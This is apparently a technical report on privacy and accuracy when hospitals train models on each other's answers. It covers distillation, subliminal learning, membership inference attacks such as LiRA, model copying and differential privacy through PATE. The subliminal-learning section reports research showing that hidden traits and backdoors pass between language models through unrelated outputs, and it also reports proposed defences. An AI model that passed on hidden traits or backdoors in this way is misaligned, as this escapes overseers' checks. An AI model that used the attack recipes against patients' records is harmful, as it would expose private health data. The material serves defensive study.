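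The entropy weighting doesn't prevent this. Fan and colleagues prove that it lowers a good party's trust in a bad one, but their proof assumes that a good party judges the others better on the cases where it is confident. That assumption fails when the parties confidently share a mistake. Their experiments with wrong labels also favor the method, because a few badly trained models disagree with a sound majority. The shared errors of language models suggest that in practice most parties may well be wrong together.

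### What hard answers lose

Hard answers leave out the model's confidence, which is what A wants for some tasks. Suppose a group of patients has a 30% chance of readmission and every hospital's model estimates this correctly. The hard answers for these patients are all "not readmitted", so a model trained on them predicts a risk close to zero. A strict confidence filter has a similar effect because it removes the patients at medium risk. Hospitals that want risk forecasts should exchange soft answers and filter less strictly.

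Hard answers can work well where each case has one right label. In *Little is Enough*, Abourayya, Kleesiek and colleagues (2023) tested FedCT, in which parties repeatedly label shared cases by majority vote and train on the result. With five parties, it beat a method that shares soft answers on three of five image collections, including CIFAR-10 (0.77 against 0.70). Both methods scored 0.78 on chest X-rays, and FedCT did worse on brain scans (0.64 against 0.68). Hard answers also suit models such as decision trees, which hospitals often use for tables of measurements. On five such tables, a popular tree-based method trained through FedCT came within 3 points of the same method trained on the pooled data.

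When ten parties each had only a few of the classes, majority voting was less accurate than federated averaging (0.63 against 0.73) because most voters had not been trained on the correct class. Requiring a 90% majority raised the accuracy of voting to 0.74.

### When there are no suitable shared cases

All the methods above need cases that every party is allowed to see and that resemble the parties' own patients. Freire and colleagues give three reasons why such cases may be unavailable: general public datasets may differ too much from the private data, the law may forbid sharing even a small set, and there may be no public data for rare diseases. Of the 51 studies they reviewed, 77% used generated, synthetic or hybrid data instead.

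FedCT's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was lower when the shared pictures were a poor match for the private ones. It was 0.77 when both came from the same source, 0.72 when some classes were much more common than others, and 0.65 when the shared pictures contained none of the private classes. So even quite unsuitable shared pictures may be useful for training.

For predicting length of stay, A's own unlabelled patients are hardly worth using, since A learns their outcomes within weeks. It needs records of the kinds of patients it rarely admits. Public databases such as MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records, may contain some, but A can use them only if they record the same measurements. For reading scans, where labelling takes a specialist's time, A probably already has plenty of useful unlabelled cases.

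### Teachers that are worse than the student

A good model can get worse by learning from weaker ones. Fan and colleagues gave half the parties linear models and found that weighting answers by trust worked better than plain averaging, because the weak parties trusted the strong ones more than the strong ones trusted them. The parties might then never agree, since a linear model can't fit a good target.

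When a party's neighbours do worse than the party itself on its labelled cases, Lanier and colleagues multiply λ by the ratio of the neighbours' accuracy to the party's. Neighbours at 0.6 therefore keep three-quarters of their influence on a party at 0.8. This is weak protection against neighbours that give bad answers, and it lowered accuracy by a point in a test where all the neighbours were honest and mostly useful. Using more neighbour-labelled data can also reduce accuracy. Combined accuracy was 0.865 when parties trained on 1,000 neighbour-labelled pictures per round but 0.855 with 1,500, perhaps because the neighbours' labels began to overwrite what each party had learned from its own.

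A sharper rule comes from Abourayya, Kleesiek and colleagues (2025), in *Whom to Trust?*. Their method, FedMosaic, weights each party's vote by its confidence on that particular case. Each party then sets

$$\lambda_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\text{loss on the joint labels} - \text{loss on own records}}{\text{loss on own records}}\right).$$

If both losses are 0.4, λ is 1. If the loss on the joint labels is 0.8, λ falls to 0.37, and at 1.2 it falls to 0.14.

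FedMosaic beat training alone in the tests, but the margin depended heavily on the data. On CIFAR-10 with two classes per party, FedMosaic reached 88.03% accuracy and training alone 88.01%. On DomainNet, which has pictures in six styles, with 30 parties holding two classes each, the figures were 87.4% and 84.6%. Federated averaging reached 31.0%, and several methods that tailor a model to each party also did worse than training alone. When the shared cases lacked some classes, FedMosaic's accuracy fell but never below that of training alone.

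Like self-trust, λ should be calculated on records kept out of training, because a near-zero loss on memorised records makes it collapse. *A Second Opinion for Every Label* (2026) reports a related problem in estimating which training labels to trust. One method inferred trust from a model's scores on its own training cases, and it lowered accuracy by 0.7 and 1.7 points in two tests because it reinforced memorised errors.

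### Traits that pass through unrelated answers

A model trained on C's answers also picks up C's habits, such as forecasting long stays because C discharges patients late. A can find such a habit by comparing C's answers with its own patients' outcomes. Language models can also pass on some traits through answers that show no sign of them.

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and named it *subliminal learning*. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. A teacher model receives an instruction such as "You love owls" and then continues lists of numbers. The researchers discard every reply that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format. They then train a student, which starts from the same base model, on the remaining lists without the owl instruction. The student often starts naming owls as its favourite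 animal and mentioning them in unrelated stories. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model.

The size of the effect depends on how the student trains. In Feng and colleagues' version, the teacher preferred cats and the student trained on 25,800 lists. The student named the cat 3% of the time when training could change all the parameters freely, and 87% of the time when training could change each block of parameters in only one direction, a common way to save memory.

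Cloud and colleagues explain the effect by the shared starting point. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the common start by a small change Δ, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. A small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by a multiple of $J^\top J\Delta$. The part of that step along Δ is proportional to $\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2$, which is never negative. So imitating the teacher on any inputs, including lists of numbers, moves the student towards the teacher's parameters, or at least not away from them. The argument does not apply if the student starts elsewhere.

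Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this condition on small language models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They trained many students on number lists under many training settings, and counted those that favoured the teacher's preferred animal more than any control student did. The control students had learned from a model without the preference.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
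|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

A common base model is therefore not strictly necessary, but without one the effect is mostly small, and in other tests it was absent. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Qwen students of an OLMo teacher with a preference for cats named the cat 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% for the untrained model, and the reverse pairing also showed no effect.

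Training on another model's answers can transfer skills as well as harmless preferences for animals. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters, then trained a copy of the original model on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions. The copy improved at counting letters but remained far below the teacher's 97.6%. A control stayed at 26.6%, and a student from a different model family learned nothing. The study also reports that the training can transfer backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a particular trigger is in the input.

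In *Distributed Subliminal Learning*, Fenoglio, Dominici and colleagues (2026) deliberately pass a skill from several models to another through answers unrelated to that skill. Ten parties each trained the same small language model further on mathematics problems, then sent a coordinator 12,000 continuations of random number lists. A fresh copy of the original model solved 10.2% of the test problems before training on all the lists and 32.2% afterwards, while the parties' own models averaged 58.9%. Parties could therefore use random lists instead of having to find shared cases, at least if they have a common base model. However, a party can't judge what an answer gives away by reading it, and Fenoglio and colleagues offer no privacy guarantee.

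There is no settled defence yet. Feng and colleagues found that penalising the student for moving away from its original parameters strengthened the transfer of traits, as did more training data. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that penalising changes in the student's outputs could suppress traits, more so early in training, but that the student then learned the task somewhat less well. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) instead looks for the trait itself, by training copies of one base model on several datasets from the same teacher. The resulting changes in parameters differ from task to task, so whatever they have in common points to a hidden trait.

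Subliminal learning is a small worry for the five hospitals because their length-of-stay models are of different types and were trained separately. It would be a larger worry if the hospitals adapted the same public language model to read clinical notes and then trained on each other's outputs. In that case, A should start its student from a different base model if it can. Otherwise, it should train a second student on answers from the unmodified public model and compare the two students on questions unrelated to the task.

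## What queries and answers reveal

Queries expose the asking hospital's patients, and answers can expose the answering hospitals' models and past patients. These leaks vary widely in size. An unencrypted query reveals everything in it, while some attacks on answers do barely better than guessing.

### Records sent out as queries

When hospital A asks the other four hospitals about its patient, all four receive the patient's record. According to *Enabling Federated Inference via Unsupervised Consensus Embedding*, legal and ethical rules often forbid sending patient records or diagnostic images this way.

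Testing the other models exposes many more people. In Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' consensus method, if five hospitals each use ten test records, asking about one new patient also means sending out the records of 50 past patients, each to four hospitals. The receiving hospitals don't get the outcomes, but they can predict them with their own models. If A only wants to know which models are good in general, it can test them on public records with the same measurements instead of its own patients' records.

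### Asking an outside language model

A hospital may also want an outside language model's help with private text, such as a doctor's notes. Hartmann, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs get help from other LLMs without revealing private information?*, tested whether a small local model can get such help without passing on private details. Google's Gemini Nano-2, a small model that runs on a phone, wrote a query based on a private problem. The larger Gemini Ultra replied with eight worked examples, which the small model used to solve the problem.

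Hartmann and colleagues measured the leak in two ways. They counted how many of the names, places, numbers and similar details in the original remained in the query. They also ran a worst-case test, in which an attacker has one complete original and 100 queries and must pick the query that came from it. Random guessing would succeed 1% of the time. The table shows the results for school maths problems, with accuracy given as a share of the large model's accuracy.

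| What the small model sends | Accuracy | Details left in the query | Queries matched to their original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.3% | none | none |
| A description of the problem | 36.7% | 2.7% | 16.4% |
| New problems of the same kind | 45.6% | 1.5% | 5.4% |
| New problems based on four private ones at once | 40.2% | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| The same problem with names and numbers replaced | 55.9% | 1.2% | 53.8% |

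Replacing names and numbers worked best and left few details, but the attacker still matched more than half of the queries because the story and style stayed the same. The attacker matched only 3.2% of short requests to a digital assistant, which have less structure to recognise. The attacker in this test already had the original text, so a match revealed only that someone had asked about it. In medicine, that can be enough to compromise privacy, because it links the reply to a person.

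This method doesn't help with length-of-stay queries, because if A changes its patient's age from 70 to 40, it gets a forecast for a different patient.

In *PAPILLON* (2024), a trusted local model similarly rewrites queries for a stronger outside model, and the privacy score is the share of listed private details that reach the outside model. This score would miss a match based on style. *Privacy-preserved LLM Cascade via CoT-enhanced Policy Learning* (2024) trains the local model to decide when to pass a query on, using privacy as one criterion. This protects only the patients whose queries stay in-house.

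A hospital could avoid outside models by running one on its own computers, but it should still check where the text ends up. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026), a study of popular programs for running language models on personal computers, found that some of the software around the model stores users' prompts on disk in plain text.

### Membership inference as a choice between two hypotheses

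The answering hospitals can expose the patients they trained on even if outsiders can only query their models. Dwork and Feldman (2018) point out in *Privacy-preserving Prediction* that Shokri and colleagues had already used only the answers of Amazon's and Google's prediction services to infer whether a record was in the training data. The same attack can fill in a missing value. If an attacker knows everything in a patient's record except an HIV result, they can try both results and see which version looks more like a training record.

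Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, treat the attack as a choice between two hypotheses: either the model's training data included this record, or they didn't. Their method, the likelihood ratio attack or LiRA, works like this:

1. The attacker collects similar records and trains many models on them, 256 in most of the tests. Half of the models train on the target record and half don't.
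2. Each model gives the true outcome of the target record some probability $p$. The attacker converts it to $\log(p/(1-p))$, because these values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the models that trained on the record and another to those that didn't.
4. The attacker queries the real model, converts its answer in the same way, and divides the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second.

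Suppose the target is a patient who was readmitted. Models that never saw the patient typically put the chance of readmission at 0.5, and models that trained on the record put it at 0.88. On the converted scale the two curves have their centres at 0 and 2, and suppose both have a standard deviation of 1. If hospital C's model answers 0.95, which converts to 2.94, the ratio is

$$\frac{e^{-(2.94-2)^2/2}}{e^{-2.94^2/2}} \approx 49.$$

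C's answer is therefore 49 times as likely if the patient was in C's training data.

The attacker needs the patient's full record, including the outcome, and data similar to C's. An insurer may have trouble getting such data, but another hospital already has them. The attacker can also skip the models trained on the target's record and train the rest before choosing whom to attack. This reduced the number of members found by at most a fifth when the attack wrongly flagged 0.1% of non-members.

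### Why false alarms matter most

Average accuracy is a poor measure of how dangerous an attack is. Carlini and colleagues compare two attacks with the same average accuracy. One is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. The other exposes people, because it identifies 0.1% of them with certainty and guesses about everyone else.

A simple older attack guesses that the records a model predicts best were in its training data. Against a model trained on CIFAR-10 pictures, it was right 60% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members. But of the 1% of pictures it was most confident were members, only 48% were. It was good only at recognising non-members, since a picture that the model predicts badly probably wasn't in the training data.

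Researchers therefore now report the *true-positive rate*, the share of members that the attack finds, at a low *false-positive rate*, the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. How certain a flag makes the attacker also depends on how common members are among the candidates. If a share $\pi$ of the candidates are members, the share of flagged people who really are members is

$$\frac{\pi \times \text{TPR}}{\pi \times \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \times \text{FPR}}.$$

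How much a membership attack reveals depends heavily on the attacker's background knowledge. If an attack finds 10% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and half of 1,000 candidates are members, it flags on average 50 members and 0.5 non-members, so a flagged candidate is about 99% likely to be a member. If only 1% of 100,000 candidates are members, the same attack flags on average 100 members and 99 non-members, so a flagged candidate is about 50% likely to be a member. Someone who checks every adult in the country against C's model therefore learns little from a flag, while someone who starts with a list of lung patients living near C can be nearly sure that a flagged patient is a member.

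### Parties that share only predictions

Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025), in *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation*, attacked a system in which ten parties train on each other's answers to shared cases. The attacker is an honest-but-curious server that chooses the shared cases, slips the target records in among them, and sees each party's answers separately.

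One version of the attack needs no extra models. The server uses the other nine parties' answers on the target record as examples of how a model answers when it hasn't trained on that record. In DS-FL, one of the three distillation methods tested, this found 22% of members on CIFAR-10 at a 1% false-positive rate. Any coordinator or asking hospital that sees everyone's answers to one case can make the same comparison. If C's model is far more confident than the others about a patient, the patient may have been C's. C's model may also be better at lung cases, which makes specialists harder to attack this way.

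In the other version, the server trains 32 copies of the target party's model on that model's answers to the shared cases, then looks for records on which the original is much more confident than the copies. This method identified up to 35.8% of the CIFAR-10 pictures used in training, at a 1% false-positive rate, when the parties had similar mixes of classes, and 12.9% when the mixes were very uneven. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, it identified only 1% to 3%, hardly more than chance. Memorisation probably explains the difference. Each party had only about 4,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, and models trained on so few classified only 55% of new pictures correctly, against 79% on Fashion-MNIST.

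A party can refuse to answer queries about its own training records, but the server can still test whether a record is among them by using a copy of the party's model or by asking about slightly altered versions of the record. Each method identified more than 4% of training records at a 1% false-positive rate, over four times the rate expected by chance. If a party refuses only queries about its training records, the refusal also reveals that the record was in its training data.

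### Language models

Membership inference attacks on language models are much weaker when the model has trained on each text only once. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to run LiRA at full strength. For models that made one pass over a dataset suited to their size, the attack's AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack ranked as the likeliest members for one model, 713 were members, while random guessing would have found about 500. Identifiable texts were still hard to extract. Even for the most exposed of the 713, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the model to reproduce the next 50 tokens. The attack grew stronger with more passes over the data, and for a model trained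 for ten passes, AUC rose from 0.57 after the first to 0.80 after the last.

The cleanest measurement is from October 2026, when Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues published *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from Ai2, with some of the text swapped. They matched documents in 7,814 pairs by source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to decide which of each pair went in. Their comparison was Ai2's own version of the model, trained on the same data without the added documents, which is a better comparison than any real attacker would have.

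For documents seen once, the attack's AUC was 0.767, but it found only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. At that rate, if one document in 500 were a member, only 0.8% of the flagged documents would be members. That share would be 17% if one in 20 were a member, and 79% if half were. Attacks that didn't use a comparison model reached an AUC of at most 0.566.

When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each source, the attack found 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange at a 1% false-positive rate, but only 5.5% of scientific papers. It found about 79% of papers that appeared eight times in the training data, although that figure comes from only about 100 pairs. A hospital that copies old notes into each new one may therefore expose its patients more than the number of passes over the data suggests.

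Some earlier studies reported much higher success because their members and non-members differed in other ways, such as date. Das and colleagues showed in 2024 that simple classifiers with no access to the model could beat the published attacks on such tests. *CheckMIABench* (2026) removed these differences for Pythia, a family of open models. At a 1% false-positive rate, one attack found members at 2.5 times the chance rate on the smallest model, but its advantage shrank on larger ones.

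*Fine-tuned* models, which are existing models trained further on a smaller set of texts, are much more exposed. *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) trained a classifier to recognise the traces of fine-tuning and reached an AUC of 0.908 on models not used in its training. *JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) attacked two fine-tuned models of a less common kind, which fill in masked words in parallel. It reached AUCs of 0.902 and 0.942 when it used the model from before fine-tuning as a comparison, but only 0.609 and 0.638 without it. If a hospital adapts a public language model to its own notes, any attacker can download that comparison model. Both attacks need the model's probabilities for individual tokens, so returning only text or a label makes them much harder.

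The table compares the image, shopping and text results at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Each row shows the share of members found and the probability that a flagged candidate is a member, if half of the candidates are members or if one in a hundred is.

| What the attack targeted | Members found | Certainty, half are members | Certainty, 1 in 100 are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 pictures (Carlini and colleagues) | 27.6% | over 99% | 74% |
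| CIFAR-10, from shared predictions (Shi and colleagues) | 19.4% | over 99% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10, one model (Carlini and colleagues) | 8.4% | 99% | 46% |
| Small language model, 20 passes over the text (Carlini and colleagues) | 1.4% | 93% | 12% |
| Shopping records, from shared predictions (Shi and colleagues) | 1.3% | 93% | 12% |
| Fashion-MNIST, from shared predictions (Shi and colleagues) | 0.35% | 78% | 3% |
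| OLMo 2, text seen once (Banaei and colleagues) | 0.19% | 66% | 2% |

The shopping records are the most similar to the hospitals' tables of measurements. On data like these, the average patient faces a small risk, but the few patients the attack finds could be those with the most unusual records.

### Hard answers

A single hard answer reveals little about membership. Suppose a model correctly labels all its training records and 92% of new ones, like the CIFAR-10 model that Carlini and colleagues attacked with the simple method. A wrong label rules out membership, but a correct one multiplies the odds of membership by only 1/0.92, which raises a 50% probability to 52%.

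An attacker can learn more by sending many slightly altered copies of a record and counting how often the label changes, since a model's labels are often more stable around records it trained on. Researchers have built attacks that use only labels, but Carlini and colleagues considered it an open question whether these work at low false-positive rates. Returning only labels is therefore a sensible precaution, unless the asking hospital needs a risk estimate.

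### Facts about a whole group

Answers can also reveal facts about a hospital's patients as a group. Shi and colleagues estimated the mix of classes in a party's training data by averaging the party's soft answers over shared cases spread evenly across the classes. This works because a model tends to give higher probabilities to the classes that were most common in its training data. One model trained mostly on pictures of cats and trucks gave pictures of horses an average probability of 0.22 for "cat" and 0.07 for "truck".

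In DS-FL, when the parties' mixes of CIFAR-10 classes were very uneven, the estimate of a party's mix was off by an average of 16 percentage points for the worst class, compared with 57 for a random guess. For hospitals, the same calculation could reveal roughly what share of C's patients die or have a particular infection. LNTrust uses the same kind of estimate to set its trust weights, so this leak is hard to separate from useful cooperation.

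The facts a model leaks about a group may be unrelated to the label it predicts. Carlini and colleagues cite a model, trained on logs from bitcoin-mining computers, that revealed whether those computers had been patched against two well-known security flaws.

An attacker can also test whether a model was trained on a whole collection of documents. Banaei and colleagues could rarely detect training on a single document, but with 13 matched pairs they detected training on a collection 80% of the time, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. Each pair matched a document from the collection with one the model had not trained on. With a weaker comparison model, the version of OLMo 2 from before that training stage, they needed 87 pairs. Training on some papers also raised the probability the model gave to papers it had never trained on, and that shift was larger than the effect of membership itself. Without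 matched non-members, an attacker could therefore easily mistake a model trained on similar documents for one trained on the collection.

### Copying a model through its answers

Hospital A's length-of-stay formula has three parameters, so three queries are enough to copy it. The formula gives 4 days for a 60-year-old without heart failure, 5 days for an 80-year-old without heart failure, and 6 days for a 60-year-old with heart failure. The first two answers show that each year of age adds 0.05 days, and the first and third show that heart failure adds 2 days. Subtracting 60 × 0.05 from 4 leaves the constant, 1. Any reasonable limit on the number of queries would allow three, so it would not protect a formula this simple.

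To copy a neural network, the attacker trains another model on its answers, as in distillation. *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a server that collects the parties' scores on public cases in every round of joint training. The server doesn't choose the cases, and it doesn't know the architecture or private data of the party whose model it wants to copy. It trains its own model on a weighted average of that party's scores from several recent rounds, with more weight on later ones. For rounds 8, 9 and 10, the weights are 8/27, 9/27 and 10/27. The copies were up to 4 percentage points more accurate than those from other attacks, and the method worked even when the public cases were unrelated to the private data.

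A hospital that lets the others train on its model's answers also lets them copy the model. A contract can forbid selling the copy or using it after the cooperation ends, but it's hard to see how the hospital could detect a breach. An attacker can also study the copy in private, without sending more queries that the owner could notice.

### Subtracting one joint answer from another

Four hospitals that share their answers can work out the fifth's from the average, as A, C, D and E did with B's forecast. Someone who sees the average both with and without one hospital can work out that hospital's answer without collusion. Suppose the five hospitals' average chance of readmission for a patient is 0.60, and the average without E is 0.70. The five answers add up to 5 × 0.60 = 3.00 and the other four to 4 × 0.70 = 2.80, so E's answer was 0.20.

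With two parties, each can work out the other's answer from a single average. If A answered 0.40 and the average is 0.60, B answered 0.80. With five parties, A can subtract its own answer and learn the average of the other four.

An attacker may get the second average by asking again when E's system is down, or after E has left the group. The jackknife also calculates the forecast leaving out each hospital in turn. If the hospitals publish those forecasts, and not just the standard error, anyone who knows the weights can work out each hospital's answer.

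Rounding helps a little. If the hospitals round both averages to two decimals, E's answer could be anywhere from 0.155 to 0.245. With one decimal it could be anything up to 0.65, but the joint forecast is also less useful. The hospitals can also release only the winning label. An attacker then learns E's vote only if E's presence changes the winner, or if the attacker knows enough of the other votes. Either way, the hospitals should refuse to answer the same query for different groups of hospitals, though an attacker can get round a simple check by changing the patient's age by a month.

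### Records that leak through a distilled model

If A trains its own model on the others' answers and then predicts alone, outsiders never query C's model. A's model also isn't trained on C's patient records, so distillation looks like a good way to protect those patients. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, using a teacher model trained on 30,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and a student trained only on the teacher's answers to 14,725 other pictures. They adapted LiRA by training many teachers and students of their own.

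On average, the attack on the student was weaker than the attack on the teacher, but many records got almost no protection. For one record in twenty, the attack's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and by less than 4 on Texas-100, a set of hospital discharge records. The records easiest to find through the teacher also tended to be the easiest to find through the student.

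The leak can happen without any query about the target. In one example, the target was a picture of a red parrot. From the model's answers to ten other pictures, only two of them of birds, the attack determined with 73% accuracy whether the parrot was in the teacher's training data. Most of the other eight showed things of a similar red, and training on the parrot had made the teacher slightly more likely to call them birds. A patient with an unusual combination of illnesses could leave the same kind of trace in C's answers about other people, and C can't remove it by refusing queries about the patient.

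Jagielski and colleagues found that records were more exposed when the student's cases included near-copies of them, so C should check the shared cases against its own records and refuse the close matches. The student also leaked less when the answers were sharper, with probabilities closer to 0 and 1. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the attack on the student found about a quarter as many members with the sharpest answers tested as with the softest, and the student stayed about as accurate. Sharpening protects only against someone who sees the student but not the answers, because anyone with the answers can reverse it. A would have the answers, so C would be protected from A's users but not from A.

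## Adding noise to limit what answers reveal

If the hospitals add a measured amount of random noise to every joint answer, they can calculate a limit on how much anyone could learn about their past patients, even with attacks that nobody has invented yet. Returning only labels, rounding averages and refusing suspicious queries make attacks harder but don't provide such a limit. The noise makes the answers less accurate, and the loss is far greater with five hospitals than with fifty.

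### What ε and δ mean

*Differential privacy* compares two datasets that differ in one item, for example with and without one patient's record. A randomised procedure $M$ is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair $D$ and $D'$ and every set $R$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in R] + \delta.$$

Suppose a system answers "readmitted" 60% of the time if a certain patient's record was in the training data, and 50% of the time if it wasn't. The probabilities of "readmitted" differ by a factor of 1.2, and those of "not readmitted" (40% and 50%) by a factor of 1.25. If δ is 0, ε has to allow for the larger factor, so it is ln 1.25, or about 0.22. A positive δ allows a small probability that the limit set by ε fails. Designers often set δ to about one over the number of records, or lower.

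The value of ε also limits membership inference. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) notes that an attacker who starts with an even chance of guessing right can be right at most $1 - (1-\delta)/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ of the time. For a tiny δ, this limit is 52.5% at ε = 0.1, 73% at ε = 1 and 99.3% at ε = 5. These are worst cases, and real attacks are usually much less accurate, but an ε of 5 or more guarantees very little by itself.

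Each answer uses up some ε, and the total a party allows over all its answers is its *privacy budget*. Calculations on the protected answers use up nothing further, so Hospital A can store them, combine them or train a model on them without weakening the guarantee. Dwork and Feldman apply the definition to the whole series of queries and answers, so the guarantee has to hold even if the asking party chooses each query after seeing the previous answers.

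### Noisy voting

Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, introduced the best-known way to protect joint answers, called PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles). It works as follows:

1. Each party trains a model on its own records, and no record belongs to two parties.
2. Each model votes for one label.
3. A coordinator counts the votes and adds separate random noise to each label's count.
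4. The coordinator releases only the label with the highest noisy count.

The noise hides the effect of any single vote, even when the result is close. The models can be of any kind, so hospitals can use ones they have already trained. The coordinator sees the votes, but CaPC carries out the same steps under encryption.

The original version used Laplace noise. In *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018) switched to Gaussian noise, which produces fewer extreme values. They put the chance of a wrong winner at about one in ten million when the lead is four times the noise's standard deviation σ, against 1.8% for Laplace noise of the same scale. But both counts are noisy, so the difference between them varies more than either one, and their own formula gives 0.23% for Gaussian noise. That is still clearly better than the 2.7% from the matching formula for Laplace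 noise.

### Why five parties are too few

With Gaussian noise, the chance that the runner-up overtakes the winner is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{erfc}\!\left(\frac{\text{lead}}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where erfc is the complementary error function, which falls quickly from 1 towards 0 as its argument grows. The table shows the result for two amounts of noise. In the larger groups, a tenth of the votes go to other labels.

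| Vote | Overturned at σ = 7 | Overturned at σ = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1, five parties | 38% | 48% |
| 5 to 0, five parties | 31% | 46% |
| 40 to 5, fifty parties | 0.02% (1 in 5,000) | 27% |
| 200 to 25, 250 parties | practically never | 0.1% |

Noise with σ = 7 has little effect on the answer from fifty parties, but it makes the answer from five parties not much better than a coin toss, even when all five agree. The noise has to hide one vote in either case, and that vote is a fifth of the total for five parties but a fiftieth for fifty.

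Length of stay is a number, so the hospitals would average their forecasts instead of voting. Dwork and Feldman protect an average by adding Laplace noise scaled to the most one party could shift it. If forecasts lie between 0 and 30 days, one of five hospitals can shift the average by up to 6 days. At ε = 1, the noise would then move a single answer by 6 days on average, too much for the forecast to be useful for a patient who will stay about a week. With 100 hospitals, it would move the answer by 0.3 days.

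### What many answers cost

To add up the cost of many votes, Papernot and colleagues' 2018 analysis uses *Rényi differential privacy*, a variant of the definition in which costs simply add. It has an order λ, a number above 1 that the analyst can choose freely. One noisy vote costs λ/σ², so $Q$ answers cost $Q\lambda/\sigma^2$. Converting the total back to the usual definition adds a term for δ:

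$$\varepsilon = \frac{Q\lambda}{\sigma^2} + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda - 1}.$$

The λ that makes this smallest is $1 + \sigma\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/Q}$, which gives

$$\varepsilon = \frac{Q}{\sigma^2} + \frac{2\sqrt{Q\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sigma}.$$

For 550 answers at σ = 40 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the two terms are 0.34 and 4.36, so ε is about 4.7. At the same σ and δ, other numbers of answers cost:

| Answers | ε | Ceiling on membership inference from an even chance |
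|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 55% |
| 10 | 0.59 | 64% |
| 100 | 1.9 | 87% |
| 550 | 4.7 | 99.1% |
| 10,000 | 25 | practically 100% |

The formula depends on $Q$ and σ only through $Q/\sigma^2$, so doubling the noise allows four times as many answers. A vote with a larger lead can tolerate more noise, and the lead grows with the number of parties. Ten times as many parties can therefore answer about a hundred times as many queries for the same ε and risk of a wrong winner.

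The five hospitals could reduce the noise to σ = 1.3, at which it would overturn a 4 to 1 vote only 5% of the time. Ten answers would then bring the total ε to 24, which is too high to protect anyone. Fifty parties using σ = 7 could give 17 answers with a total ε of 4.7.

No realistic group of hospitals could take noisy votes on every patient and keep a strong privacy guarantee. If A asked about all 20,000 patients it admits in a year, ε would reach 39 even at σ = 40. PATE instead uses distillation, in which A trains a student model on the noisy winners for a limited number of cases that aren't sensitive. A can then use the student without limit, or publish it, because everything the student learned from the parties came from protected results. In the 2016 experiments, 250 models each learned to read handwritten digits from a separate part of the MNIST collection. On average, each model was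 right 84% of the time, while their noisy vote was right 93% of the time. A student trained on only 100 noisy labels and thousands of unlabelled digits was right 98% of the time at ε = 2.04.

### Cheaper answers when the parties agree

The formula calculates the privacy loss from every answer as if the vote were as close as possible. Suppose 240 of 250 models vote "not readmitted" and ten vote "readmitted", with σ = 40. The noise overturns this result 0.0024% of the time, or 0.0028% if one model switches sides. Either way the answer is almost certainly "not readmitted", so it reveals almost nothing about that model's vote. Papernot and colleagues prove a bound on the privacy loss that approaches zero as the chance of overturning the vote does, and for each answer they use the lower of this bound and the general one.

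Their 2018 version also gives no answer when there is no clear majority. It first adds noise to the largest count and checks it against a threshold, usually 60% to 80% of the number of models, and holds the real vote only if the noisy count passes. Close votes use the most privacy budget and are the most likely to be wrong, so skipping them saves budget and improves the student's training data.

The table compares the general formula with the reported results. The formula column covers only the answers, while the reported ε also includes the threshold checks.

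| Task | Models | Answers | ε by the formula | ε reported | Student | Trained on all the data without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 250 | 286 | 3.0 | 1.97 | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| House numbers in photos | 250 | 3,098 | 12.3 | 4.96 | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Census records | 250 | 524 | 4.2 | 1.90 | 83.7% | 85.0% |
| 150 printed characters | 5,000 | 10,762 | 10.0 | 2.03 | 75.5% | 82.2% |

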